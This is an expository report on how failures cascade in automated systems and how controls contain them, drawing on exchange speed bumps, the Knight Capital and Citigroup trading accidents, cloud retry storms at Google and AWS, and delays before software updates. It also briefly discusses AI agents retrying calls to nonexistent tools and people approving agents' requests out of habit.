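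A near copy of the speed bump had no clear benefit. In July 2017, NYSE American introduced a 350-microsecond delay, which applied to messages in both directions (SEC, 2019). Zhu found no significant change in liquidity (how easily and cheaply people can trade) or in how well prices reflected information, either there or on other exchanges. This may be because NYSE American sold firms space for their computers next to its own, which, according to Zhu, effectively let them bypass the delay. In November 2019, NYSE announced plans to remove the speed bump to improve market quality (NYSE, 2019).

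Making exchanges faster had no clear effect either. When NYSE Arca and NYSE National moved to a faster trading system in 2017 and 2018, Zhu found slightly more high-frequency trading but no significant change in liquidity. However, Zhu cites work by Shkilko and Sokolov, who found that trading costs fell when bad weather disrupted the fastest firms' microwave links and removed their speed advantage. Unlike a uniform delay, the weather slowed some traders relative to others.

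These results concern costs and the accuracy of prices, and do not show whether a delay made prices less volatile. Zhu found larger improvements in liquidity for volatile shares, but a market with narrow spreads can still crash later the same day.

### Counting small crashes on Nasdaq

The most direct evidence on crashes comes from a Nasdaq order type, the Midpoint Extended Life Order. These orders are hidden from other traders and trade only with each other, at the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices. When Nasdaq introduced them in March 2018, each order had to wait half a second before it could trade. In May 2020 Nasdaq cut the wait to ten milliseconds.

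Gonçalves, Kräussl and Levin, in *Dark Trading and Financial Markets Stability*, used this change to separate the effects of waiting and secrecy. They studied 1,342 shares and funds from 2018 to 2020 and looked for mini-flash crashes, which are sudden price moves, up or down, that are extreme for that day. The crashes lasted 31 seconds on average, and ten minutes later an average of 92 per cent of the move had reversed.

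When the orders had a half-second wait, an increase of 0.1 percentage points in their share of Nasdaq trading was associated with 0.22 fewer crashes per security per week, compared with 0.05 fewer when the wait was ten milliseconds. The researchers attribute about 79 per cent of the benefit to the delay.

This evidence is interesting, but the estimate looks too large. The orders made up about 1.2 per cent of trading in the securities that had crashes. At 0.22 fewer crashes for each tenth of a percentage point, they would have prevented about 2.6 crashes per security per week, but the recorded average was below one. Crashes would therefore have been several times as common without the orders, yet the researchers acknowledge that their chart shows little visible change after the orders were introduced. Their second statistical method gave an effect less than half as large. *Do "speed bumps"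 prevent accidents in financial markets?* (Gonçalves, Kräussl and Levin, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, compared Nasdaq with other exchanges and found 4.7 per cent fewer crashes, a much more plausible result.

Where investors used more of these orders, the remaining crashes were somewhat larger, lasted longer and reversed less. The researchers warn against extrapolating from such a small part of the market.

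A more basic problem for studying cascades is that the sample excluded most of the events in which a fault might have spread from one security to another. The researchers found about 221,000 crashes, then removed the 86 per cent that coincided with crashes in at least 25 other securities. This was reasonable for their question, because they did not expect a single order type on one exchange to affect those crashes.

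The half-second wait also did not slow the programs that react to one another, because it applied only to investors who chose this order type, often for large trades. If the orders did prevent crashes, they may have done so by hiding large trades, which gave fast programs less to react to. That would lower the loop's gain, and a delay on every order would not have the same effect.

### From fairer trading to fewer cascades

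Fairer trading could plausibly make markets more stable. Firms that lose less to snipers can offer more shares near the current price. Each sale then moves the price less and triggers fewer further sales, which lowers the feedback loop's gain. Zhu's finding that trades moved prices slightly less after IEX joined the national market is consistent with this, although the result is only weakly significant and comes from ordinary trading days. But protection from snipers would not have removed the doubts about data and cancelled trades that drove many buyers away in 2010.

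The delay itself has almost no effect on a loop. Suppose programs react to one another once a millisecond with a gain of 1.5, so that one sale grows to a round of about a million sales in 34 milliseconds. A delay of 350 microseconds in each direction stretches this to 58 milliseconds. The programs still make the same decisions, and nobody could notice the problem in the extra 24 milliseconds. The fund company's program in 2010 used the previous minute's trading volume, so the delay would hardly have affected it. Even a delay of a full millisecond is unlikely to stop a cascade. SEC staff accepted delays of up to that length because traders already face comparable delays between exchanges, as the National Law Review reports.

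Simulations have studied fast trading and crashes more directly. Gonçalves and colleagues cite a simulation by Leal and others in which high-frequency traders made prices more volatile and played a central part in flash crashes. But removing such traders, or changing how they trade, is a much bigger intervention than delaying them all by 350 microseconds.

The case for batch auctions is stronger than the case for speed bumps, because batch auctions change how the market sets prices. Supporters expect them to attract more offers and to give trading programs a fixed time to calculate, so that firms don't have to sacrifice reliable code for speed. An exchange would also have time to report each result before the next auction, which could help in a crash like the one in 2010, when late trade reports may have kept buyers away.

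The intervals under discussion, from a tenth of a second to a second, may still be far too short to cushion large orders. *From Walras' auctioneer to continuous time double auctions* (2015) models how orders build up between auctions. In continuous trading, trades keep using up the offers close to the current price, so even a modest order can move the price noticeably. With periodic auctions, those offers accumulate between auctions and make the price less sensitive. But for an order worth one to ten per cent of a day's trading, auctions in the model must be five minutes to an hour apart to have a substantial effect. An hourly auction might cushion a large sale, but traders who did not want to wait would probably trade elsewhere between auctions.

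## Human checks on runaway orders at Knight Capital and Citigroup

Speed bumps and auctions deal with orders that have already reached an exchange. A trading firm can stop a bad order earlier, with an automatic limit, a warning that a trader has to confirm, or staff who watch a screen. Two firms that had such controls still sent out billions of dollars in unintended orders. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital traded by mistake for about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. On 2 May 2022, a trader in Citigroup's London business meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order to sell about $444 billion.

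Regulators investigated both cases and published precise timelines. Both firms settled, so no court tested the findings. Regulators mostly publish such findings when controls fail, so they rarely record cases in which a warning made a trader cancel a wrong order.

### Old code on the eighth server

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. Its SMARS program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the failure to Power Peg, a function of SMARS that Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of SMARS and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

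In July 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for a new New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused its flag, a yes-or-no setting that had once switched Power Peg on. But a technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. Knight did not require a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake. The flag therefore started the new code on seven servers but Power Peg on the eighth.

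Knight had installed the code in stages from 27 July, a common precaution. However, the exchange's programme did not begin until 1 August, so the servers had presumably received no real orders with this flag before then, and Knight learned very little from the five days in between.

When the market opened at 9:30 a.m., the eighth server began sending orders continuously. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders had been filled, but this signal never reached SMARS. From 212 small customer orders, Knight made over four million trades totaling 397 million shares, an average of nearly 1.9 million shares per order.

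Knight's server kept repeating itself without needing one surplus order to cause the next, so the number of surplus orders grew roughly in proportion to time. In the worked example, by contrast, each faulty action caused 1.5 more. If Knight's server had worked at half the speed, it would have sent about half as many surplus orders by the time somebody stopped it.

By the end, Knight owned about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others, which it had to buy back. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than ten per cent while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading. The Trade reported that the stock exchange afterwards reviewed trading in 148 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, so Knight had to close nearly all its positions in the market.

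### Ninety-seven emails and a wrong repair

Knight's systems had produced a warning an hour and a half before the opening. From about 8:01 a.m., some orders for early trading ran into the same installation error, and an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails that named SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and employees generally did not read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the opening or used them to find the fault afterwards.

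More time would probably not have helped Knight, because the error emails had already been arriving for 89 minutes. The firm needed someone assigned to read them who knew that a function retired in 2003 should not appear in an error message. According to the SEC, a procedure for monitoring these messages could have prevented the losses.

After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that collected trades the system could not match to customers' orders. Their monitoring program did not show the account's limit or raise an alarm when the account exceeded it. The account also held trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly trace them. The program's reports ran late when trading was heavy.

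The Knight account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not block new orders. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second that morning, so a limit that blocked orders could have stopped the router within about a second, while people were still working out what they were seeing.

Knight's technicians then tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. That code was the only thing keeping Power Peg switched off on those servers, so although undoing the latest change is often a sensible response to a fault, here it let further customer orders start the old function there too. If orders were spread evenly across the eight servers, the share reaching faulty code rose from one in eight to all of them.

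The technicians acted quickly enough but misdiagnosed the problem. Disconnecting the router before looking for the cause would have stopped it from sending more orders, but it would also have interrupted service to customers. Knight had no written guidance on when an employee should disconnect the router, and the SEC concluded that the technicians needed such guidance.

### Ten million dollars a minute

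A loss of $460 million in 45 minutes is about $10.2 million a minute. If the loss had built up evenly, stopping the router after five minutes would have limited it to about $51 million and saved about $409 million. The SEC's figure of $460 million is close to the $461.1 million that Knight Capital Group (2012) reported in October. The widely quoted $440 million comes from Knight Capital Group's (2012) statement the day after the accident and would make the saving about $391 million.

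The loss probably did not build up evenly. As Popper (2012) reported in the New York Times, Knight lost the money when it sold the shares it had accidentally bought, so the loss also depended on the prices it got later. The failed repair may have made the later minutes much more expensive. If it came after 20 minutes and made the router lose money eight times as fast, stopping after five minutes would have held the loss to about $10 million. But trading is often heaviest just after the opening, which could have made the first five minutes worse than average.

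### From $58 million to $444 billion

Citigroup's accident began with a typing error and a misleading number on a screen. Two British regulators fined the firm for it: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how firms behave in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that oversees their financial soundness. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes what happened to the order almost minute by minute, and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) adds the history of the firm's controls.

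A client wanted to sell futures on a world share index, and the trader planned to hedge part of the resulting risk by selling a basket of European shares. The order-entry system had one field for the basket's value in dollars and another for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created a basket of about $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks.

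The trader then checked a field that normally showed the basket's value. The price feed behind it was not working, so the software multiplied the 58 million units by −1 instead of by the price, and the field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total, but the trader did not check them.

At 8:56 a.m., a pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Of the 711, 65 concerned hard limits, which no trader could override. The rest concerned soft limits, which the trader could override with a single click, without scrolling down. The warning about the basket's total value was at the bottom of the list and, because of the missing data, showed only that the total could not be found.

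The trader overrode the soft limits. The hard limits, which capped each order at $2 billion or 200 million shares, still cancelled 58 orders worth $248 billion. But orders in the faulty basket averaged only about $1.3 billion, so most of them passed. The average order in the intended basket would have been about $166,000, roughly a twelve-thousandth of the dollar limit.

A final box showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The trading system rejected seven orders because of missing data and closed markets. It then began executing the other 284 sell orders in small pieces scheduled over the rest of the day.

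Within seconds, the system showed staff 284 alerts, one for each of these very large orders. The team that normally monitored these alerts was on leave, and the stand-in team usually dealt with outside clients' orders. As European markets fell, the stand-in team answered clients' questions, rang other trading desks and searched the news for a cause, but did not connect the fall with the alerts in its own monitoring system. A third team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team sent an email at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the selling had stopped.

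The trader found the mistake by checking a separate risk system at 9:07. It showed a growing short exposure of $800 million, which would lose money if share prices rose, instead of the expected long exposure of just over $1 billion. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the order at 9:10:30. By then Citigroup had sold shares worth $1.4 billion, about 24 times the intended amount, and it lost $48 million. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside Britain had fallen to just over four per cent below its previous close.

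| Stage | Type of control | Value of orders stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on each order | Hard limit | $248 billion |
| List of 711 warnings | Warning the trader could override | None |
| Final confirmation | Question to the trader | None |
| Missing data or closed markets | Automatic rejection | $7 billion |
| Limits during trading | Automatic suspension | $163 billion |
| 284 alerts about large orders | Alert to staff | None |
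| Trader's cancellation | Manual stop | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the cancellation | | $1.4 billion |

Automatic controls stopped about 94 per cent of the basket by value, while the warnings and alerts stopped none of it. The suspensions still depended partly on people, because staff could release suspended orders. Despite the automatic controls, the system had already sold some shares from 283 of the 284 orders when the trader cancelled.

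The slow selling schedule limited the damage. In almost 14 minutes, the system sold less than one per cent of the $189 billion it had accepted. This schedule is an action delay, but traders use it to avoid moving the price rather than for safety. It helped only because the trader found the error while most of the basket was still unsold.

### Confirming an order and being able to refuse it

A person who must click "OK" before an order can proceed is, at least on paper, a review gate. To refuse a bad order, that person needs to know what the order will do, and needs the time to check it and the authority to stop it. The Citigroup trader could have clicked "Cancel all" at the list of warnings, and nothing in the regulators' accounts suggests that the trader had only seconds to decide. But the trader lacked usable information, because the important warning was hard to find in the list and did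 not include the total.

At the final box, the trader also had the order's actual total, about 3,400 times the intended amount, and still clicked "OK". A human check therefore needs information, time and authority, but these may not be enough. The trader had already checked a number that looked right, and may have treated the last box as routine.

The PRA describes an earlier incident that makes this more plausible. In November 2020, a Citigroup trader closed a pop-up that correctly stated that price limits would apply to some orders. The trader explained that these pop-ups appeared often. That year, internal auditors had found that nobody monitored whether traders had good reasons to override the soft limits, so the firm could not tell careful overrides from habitual ones. People can also come to approve AI agents' requests by habit.

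The FCA still argues that well-designed warnings give traders a moment to reconsider. A single line with the total value would have been a better warning than 711 lines. The system could also have asked the trader to retype the total, which is harder to do without reading it. But traders might get used to that too, especially if the system required this for every order.

By 9:07 the same trader was much better placed to stop the order, because the second system calculated the risk separately, the trader knew roughly what it should show, and the trader could cancel their own order. The stand-in team had alerts but did not recognise what they meant, and Knight's staff could see the growing position but not its source. In both accidents, an independent figure next to the expected one would have helped more than additional alerts.

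### Limits that act before an order leaves

Regulators had called for automatic limits well before either accident. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) requires brokers to check orders before they reach the market and treats controls that act only after a trade as inadequate. It gives the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If people take two minutes to notice, the program will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

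A limit checked before each order has almost no correction delay. It blocks the first order over the threshold without anyone having to notice a problem, find its cause or reach a colleague. This is the best argument for automatic limits, and both accidents support it. Knight's faulty router needed a check that compared the orders it sent with those it had received. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on a basket's total value since 2013, and in 2022 that limit was $4 billion. The same limit in London would have cancelled the whole $444 billion basket before any of it reached the market.

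But a hard limit also blocks correct orders, and people may then mishandle them. In May 2018, according to the PRA, Citigroup had to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares for a client at the closing price, so that the two trades would cancel out. The exchange rejected both orders because each was worth more than €20 million. At first, staff noticed only the rejected purchase. They split it in two, but only the first part, for two million shares, reached the closing auction in time. They found the rejected sale after the auction. The purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

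The exchange's limit had worked as designed, and the client's request was legitimate. The repair caused the loss, and a repair may also have caused much of Knight's loss. Citigroup's system later checked orders against each exchange's limits before sending them, which should prevent the same accident.

Staff also tend to loosen a limit that blocks too many good orders. One of Citigroup's controls suspended trading in a stock once its price had moved by a set percentage since the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices swing widely, staff raised this threshold from 5 to 15 per cent, presumably because ordinary orders kept reaching it. They did not review it again until after the accident in 2022, during which the control suspended only eight orders. The FCA found that the old threshold would have suspended more. If the increase had had an end date, staff would have had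 to reconsider it.

Even a well-maintained limit doesn't stop errors that fall below it. After the accident, Citigroup gave its London desk the $4 billion limit for baskets, but this would still allow a $3.9 billion basket, 67 times as large as the trader intended. If the existing $100 million soft limit had been hard, it would have blocked both that basket and the actual one. But it would probably also have blocked legitimate trades, since the client's trade that morning involved more than $1 billion. One solution is to require a second person to approve baskets between $100 million and $4 billion, if there are few enough for that person to check each one properly.

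Some brokers told the SEC that its rule would be costly and repeat checks that firms already made. The SEC kept the rule broad but let firms choose their own limits. It also exempted some services that only forward orders between exchanges, because those orders have just passed the same checks, though the services must still block orders that look wrong or duplicated. Neither the brokers' objections nor the SEC's response measures how many good orders the limits block on an ordinary day.

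In January 2021, Citigroup switched off a check that seemed redundant, and a software bug switched off several others with it, including the one that blocked duplicate orders. In May, the system sent an exchange about 600 orders a second for the same client order. Citigroup's monitoring showed nothing because its alerts came from the control that was off. The exchange noticed at 2:27 p.m. Citigroup's technicians asked a trading desk for approval before cancelling the order, and they had cancelled it by 2:45. At 600 orders a second, the system could have sent about 650,000 of its 1.07 million orders in those 18 minutes. The PRA's account does not separate the wait for approval from the rest of the response. Any such wait delays the correction, though, so an emergency stop should not need the same approval as a new trade.

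## Retries and automated recovery in cloud computing

Programs in cloud computing routinely repeat requests, usually for good reason, unlike Citigroup's system, which should never have sent the same client order 600 times a second. When a phone app gets no response from a server within a few seconds, it sends the request again. If one request in ten fails at random, allowing up to three retries cuts the failure rate to about one in 10,000.

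Retries do harm when requests fail because the server is overloaded. Clients resend each failed request, which adds to the load and makes more requests fail. Engineers call this a retry storm. The retries can keep the service down for hours, even if the fault that started the storm lasted only seconds.

### Why the service stays down

Suppose a server can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700 new ones a second from its clients, the programs that use it. Each client stops waiting for an answer after two seconds. If a short fault leaves 5,000 requests in a queue and the server works through them in order, a new request takes five seconds to reach the front. By then its client stopped waiting three seconds ago, so the server is running at full capacity without doing any useful work.

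Without retries, the queue would shrink by 300 requests a second, and after ten seconds answers would arrive in time again. But if clients try each request four times, the load rises to 2,800 requests a second and the queue grows by 1,800 a second. Engineers can't stop this growth by repairing the original fault, because that fault is already gone.

Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) named this pattern in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*. In a metastable failure, a feedback loop keeps a system overloaded and doing very little useful work after the trigger has gone. Before the trigger, the system is in a vulnerable state, in which it can carry its load but a temporary overload could start the failure. Brooker (2021), an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), recommended the paper but thought it overstated its novelty, since control engineers and others have long known about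 similar problems.

Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) worked out in *Metastable Failures in the Wild* how low the load must be to rule out such a failure. If overload doesn't reduce the server's capacity, the safe load is the capacity divided by the largest factor by which the feedback loop can multiply the load. With a capacity of 1,000 requests a second and four tries per request, the safe load is 250 requests a second. The server in the example is therefore vulnerable at 700, even though it seems to have plenty of spare capacity. If retries were unlimited, it would be vulnerable at any load.

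Companies accept this risk because idle servers are expensive. In one of the paper's examples, a database can handle 300 requests a second. A cache, which stores recent answers, handles nine requests in ten, so the system can serve 3,000 a second. If the cache fails, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can handle. Its answers then time out before they can refill the cache, so the overload continues.

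### Metastable failures in practice

Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, including one at Twitter that they could examine from the inside. Retries sustained more than half of the failures in the public reports. The outages lasted from about ten minutes to more than three days, most often four to ten hours. About 45 per cent of the triggers were engineers' mistakes or undetected bugs.

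In over 55 per cent of the cases, engineers recovered the system partly by reducing its load directly, for example by refusing some requests. This figure partly reflects how the researchers chose the cases, because they treated such measures as a sign of metastable failure. They also used their own judgement where reports were vague, and companies mostly publish reports about severe outages. The study therefore describes these failures but does not show how often an overloaded service recovers by itself.

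A large burst of resource-intensive operations overloaded one of the systems, a cluster of database servers, but it recovered by itself once the burst ended. This fits the formula, since the cluster had been running at 10 to 30 per cent of its capacity, which left room for the retries.

The failure at Twitter happened without retries, so a limit on retries would not have stopped it. During a load test on a busy day, requests piled up in a queue and filled the memory. The program then spent more time clearing memory, which slowed its work and lengthened the queue. Engineers reduced the load three times, but the share of successful requests stayed below the target until they restarted the service.

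### What a wait between attempts changes

The usual advice is to make clients wait before they retry. Suppose the server in the example is down for a long time and every attempt fails. Clients either retry as soon as the two-second timeout ends or wait another eight seconds first. The table shows how many requests arrive each second in each case.

| Time since failures began | Immediate retries | Eight-second wait | Retries capped at 10% |
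|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| 5 seconds | 2,100 | 700 | 770 |
| 15 seconds | 2,800 | 1,400 | 770 |
| 25 seconds | 2,800 | 2,100 | 770 |
| 35 seconds and later | 2,800 | 2,800 | 770 |

The wait delays the full load from second six to second 30 but doesn't reduce it. By then, the server receives 2,800 requests per second, made up of 700 new requests and 700 each of second, third and fourth attempts at older ones. A cap of one retry for every ten new requests keeps the load at 770 requests per second, which the server can handle once it works again.

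*What is Backoff For?* (Brooker, 2022) explains that waiting before a retry reduces load when a fixed number of programs each send one request at a time, because a program that is waiting sends nothing new. If each request takes a tenth of a second, 100 such programs send 1,000 requests a second. If every request fails and each program pauses for 0.9 seconds after a failure, they send 100 a second. Waiting doesn't reduce the load on a website with a million visitors, because new visitors keep arriving and don't know that others are waiting.

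Brooker's simulations also found that waiting had almost no effect on how much retries multiplied the load when there were a very large number of clients, but worked well with a limited number of clients that each sent one request at a time. The benefit of waiting depends on how many requests can be in progress at once, so a single program that starts a new task for every request can behave like many clients.

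Waiting can also help during a short overload, if the clients don't all retry together. Suppose the service is unreachable for eight seconds. By the end, 5,600 requests have failed, and immediate retries would have raised the load to 2,800 a second. With the fixed eight-second wait, clients resend the failed requests between seconds 10 and 18, adding 700 a second to the 700 new ones. The queue grows by 400 a second, and after five seconds answers are late again. If each client instead waits for a random time of up to a minute, the same retries add at most about 93 requests a second, and the load stays below 800.

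Engineers call this random variation jitter. They usually combine it with exponential backoff, which roughly doubles the wait after each failure. Google Cloud's documentation recommends waits that grow to a maximum, typically 32 or 64 seconds, with up to one second of random delay added each time. That second is enough to stop clients from retrying at exactly the same moment, but if 10,000 clients fail together and their waits grow to 32 seconds, most will still retry within a few seconds of one another. If each client instead picked a random moment within those 32 seconds, about 310 would retry each second.

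### Capping retries

*Handling Overload*, a chapter of Google's handbook for engineers, describes two limits on retries in the company's own services. A client tries each request at most three times, and it retries only while retries make up less than ten per cent of its requests, a limit called a retry budget. In the worst case, the first limit alone lets the load grow almost threefold, while the two together hold it to about 1.1 times the original. In the worked example, the retry budget raises the safe load from 250 requests a second to 909, so the operator can use most of the server's capacity without the risk of a retry storm.

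When every attempt fails, each failure triggers one retry until the client reaches its retry limit, so the gain (the number of retries each failure causes) is one. A retry budget, which limits retries to a fraction of requests, lowers the gain to about a tenth. Each client can apply the budget using only its own records.

Retries multiply when one service depends on another. If three layers each try three times, one user request can become 27 requests at the bottom. Google therefore lets only the layer directly above the overloaded one retry. When that layer stops retrying, it returns an error code that means the layers above should not retry.

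A retry budget causes some requests to fail that would have succeeded on another attempt. Brooker (2022), in *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers*, simulated 100 clients of a service that failed at random, and always allowing three retries gave the highest success rate. He prefers a budget in which each successful call earns a client a tenth of a retry. At low failure rates, this works almost as well as always allowing three retries. When nearly everything fails, clients earn almost nothing and soon stop retrying.

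The budget worked less well when Brooker divided the same traffic among 1,000 clients, because each began with saved retries and made too few calls to use them up. If 10,000 clients start with ten saved retries each, they can send 100,000 retries before the budget limits them. Under an alternative rule that stopped all retries after too many failures, many clients stopped too early because each judged the failure rate from only a few calls. Clients could share their records, but they would then have to find and contact one another, which adds a lot of complexity that has to work during an outage.

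Neither rule helps if there are too many new requests. If a fault cuts the server's capacity to 600, a demand of 700 overloads it even without retries. The operator then has to add capacity or refuse some requests. Refusing requests also takes work, and Google warns that this alone can overload a server. Google's clients therefore hold back some requests when the server has recently rejected many.

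### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

In June 2025, a Google Cloud outage lasted longer because programs all restarted at the same time. According to Google's account, which its customer Ventrata copied in full in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), the outage began in Service Control, the program that checks whether each request is authorised and within the customer's quota.

At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, a policy with blank fields entered Service Control's database and reached every region within seconds. New code in Service Control could not handle the blank fields, so the program crashed, restarted and crashed again in every region. Google had released the code region by region, but the code only ran after a policy change, so the staged release had not exposed the bug. Engineers identified the cause within ten minutes. Within 40 minutes, they had turned off the new code everywhere,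 using a switch they had prepared in advance.

Smaller regions then began to recover. In some of the larger ones, such as us-central1, so many copies of Service Control restarted together, without randomised exponential backoff to spread them out, that they overloaded the database they all read. Engineers limited how many copies could start and redirected some traffic to other databases, but full recovery in us-central1 took up to about two hours and 40 minutes. The restarts kept that region down for up to two hours after the original fault was gone.

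Larger regions recovered slowly although they had the same fault and received the same repair as smaller ones, which is good evidence that simultaneous restarts caused the extra delay. Google doesn't report how many copies restarted or how much each of the engineers' measures helped. But spreading out restarts doesn't have to take long. Suppose 10,000 copies each need to read the database once, and it can serve 100 reads a second. The reads would take at least 100 seconds in total, and random waits of up to three minutes would spread them out to an average of about 56 a second.

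Google promised to check whether all its systems use randomised backoff. It also plans to let requests through when Service Control's checks fail. This would keep customers' programs running during such a fault, but some customers could then exceed their quotas, which might overload other services.

### Amazon, 19–20 October 2025

AWS had a longer outage in its Northern Virginia region that October, after an unusual delay in an automated process. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the delay led to the removal of the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services depend on.

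Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's directory of addresses. A program called the Planner regularly makes a new plan of which addresses the directory should list, and three independent copies of another program, the Enactor, apply these plans. Each Enactor checks once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the one in use. It then updates directory entries one by one, which is normally quick.

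That night, one Enactor was unusually slow. While it was still working through its entries, another Enactor finished applying a much newer plan and began to delete old ones. The slow Enactor then reached DynamoDB's main entry and replaced the new plan with its old one, relying on a check that had been correct at the start but was now out of date. Moments later, the other Enactor deleted the old plan, as it was supposed to, although this plan was now in use. This left the entry without any addresses and in a state that none of the Enactors could repair.

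A check becomes less reliable as more time passes between the check and the action. The late checkers of language models had a similar problem, since they gave advice about estimates that had since changed. Slowing the Enactors would have given plans more time to become outdated. It would be better to compare the plans again at each update, and to refuse the update if a newer plan is already in use. AWS switched off both programs worldwide until it could correct the flaw and add protections against wrong plans, but it doesn't describe the correction in detail.

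Engineers restored the addresses by hand, but other services were by then in trouble.

| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | DynamoDB's addresses disappear |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers restore the addresses |
| 4:14 a.m. | They limit new work for the server manager and begin to restart it |
| 5:28 a.m. | The server manager has recovered, and new machines start again |
| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers turn off automatic failover for load balancers |
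| 11:23 a.m. | They begin to relax the limits on requests |
| 1:50 p.m. | EC2 works normally |

EC2 is AWS's service for renting out virtual machines. Its server manager holds a lease on each physical server and has to renew it every few minutes, which requires the DynamoDB database. While the database was unreachable, leases expired. When the database came back, the server manager tried to renew so many leases that the attempts timed out, and each failed attempt added more work to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". It fits the definition of a metastable failure because the server manager still made no progress after the database was working again.

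Engineers had no established procedure for the collapse, which continued for up to 109 minutes while they tried several measures. They then limited incoming work and restarted selected parts of the server manager, which emptied the queues in those parts. All leases were back 74 minutes later. This is fairly strong evidence that waiting alone would not have ended the collapse. How much the limit contributed is unclear, because the restarts began at the same time.

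Customers could start new machines again from 5:28 a.m., but the limits blocked many of their requests until AWS relaxed them hours later. AWS wants future limits to depend on the length of the queue, so that they tighten before a backlog becomes unmanageable.

### Repairs that removed healthy machines

The recovery of EC2 set off another loop. New machines started, but the backlog delayed their network settings. AWS's load balancers, which distribute traffic among machines, use automatic health checks to remove broken ones. The checks began before the settings had arrived, so healthy machines failed one check and passed the next, and the system kept removing and restoring them.

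These changes overloaded the health-check system and delayed its checks. Automatic failover, which directs traffic away from a part of the region that seems to have failed, then took more machines out of service. When engineers turned failover off, the healthy machines returned and the connection errors stopped. The engineers turned it on again at 2:09 p.m., soon after EC2 recovered.

Stopping the automated repair worked because the machines were healthy. If they had been broken, customers' requests would have gone to machines that could not answer. AWS therefore plans to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove during such a failover. This is a sensible compromise because the system can still remove a few broken machines, but a faulty check cannot remove most of the healthy ones.

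Automated repair also prolonged the outage of Redshift, Amazon's service for analysing large datasets. When some of its machines could not renew their credentials, the system tried to replace the machines, but EC2 could not supply new ones. The half-finished replacements made customers' databases unavailable, and AWS did not restore the last of the databases until 4:05 a.m. the following day. Checking that new machines were available before starting the replacements would have helped here.

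AWS is also building a test of how its server manager recovers. Engineers could have seen the collapse in such a test before it happened in a real outage. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) proposes finding such weaknesses even earlier, using mathematical models, simulations and programs that imitate a service. The paper demonstrates the method only on a simple example, so we don't yet know how well it works on a system as large as EC2.

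### Outages in 2026 and retries by AI agents

Automatic failover also spread an outage in Google Cloud's London region on 20 October 2026, according to an incident report by Google Cloud (2026). One of the region's three zones lost power at 7:00 a.m. local time. Nine minutes later, automated systems began to send that zone's work to the other two, and the sudden demand used up their spare capacity. Parts of the region that had not lost power then produced errors too.

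Power returned to the computer halls by 8:20, but engineers did not start restoring traffic until 11:45. Storage devices first had to recover from the sudden loss of power, and bringing some services back sooner would have made things worse. The engineers also restored traffic gradually so that the backlog could clear. The delay was useful because repairs were under way and people checked the results before ending it, whereas a fixed one-hour pause would have ended too early.

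On 27 February 2026, a configuration change at Google reduced the capacity of a safety filter shared by all its Gemini language models. For almost two hours, customers received overload errors, which often cause client programs to retry. Engineers reversed the change and added capacity. The conditions for a retry storm were present, but Google's report on the outage mentions neither retries nor AI agents.

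AI agents can also waste retries on requests that could never succeed. tianpan.co (2026), a personal blog, cites a benchmark of 200 tasks in which 466 of 513 retries were calls to tools that did not exist. After each failed call, the agent tried again with a slightly different made-up tool. The figure is second-hand and may not apply to current agents, but it shows a kind of failure that waiting can't fix. A program could check each tool name against the list of real tools and reject calls that don't match before sending them.

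An agent that waits for each result before its next step is also a one-at-a-time client in Brooker's sense, so delaying it does reduce the load. This advantage disappears if the agent runs many calls in parallel or if users keep starting new agents. A retry budget would still work, but only if it counts reworded attempts as retries. Otherwise, if an agent changes a few words each time, every attempt could count as a new request.

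## Waiting before installing software updates

Waiting before installing a software update helps if somebody finds and removes a harmful version in the meantime, just as waiting before a retry helps if the server recovers. Since 2025, many programs that install software have offered such a delay, and some now apply it by default.

Most software contains packages, which are pieces of code that other people wrote and published for anyone to use. JavaScript developers get theirs mainly from npm, a public registry that belongs to GitHub. When a package manager installs a package, it also installs every other package that one depends on. As soon as a package's maintainer publishes a new version, anyone can install it. Update bots such as Dependabot check for new versions and propose code changes to the projects that use them, and some projects accept these changes automatically.

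An attacker who steals one maintainer's password can reach thousands of machines without attacking any of them directly. On 31 March 2026, a harmful version of axios, a popular package for sending web requests, appeared on npm at 00:20. According to GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning*, Dependabot added it to a public project five minutes later, and at least 895 public projects switched to a harmful version during the attack.

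### A package that infects other packages

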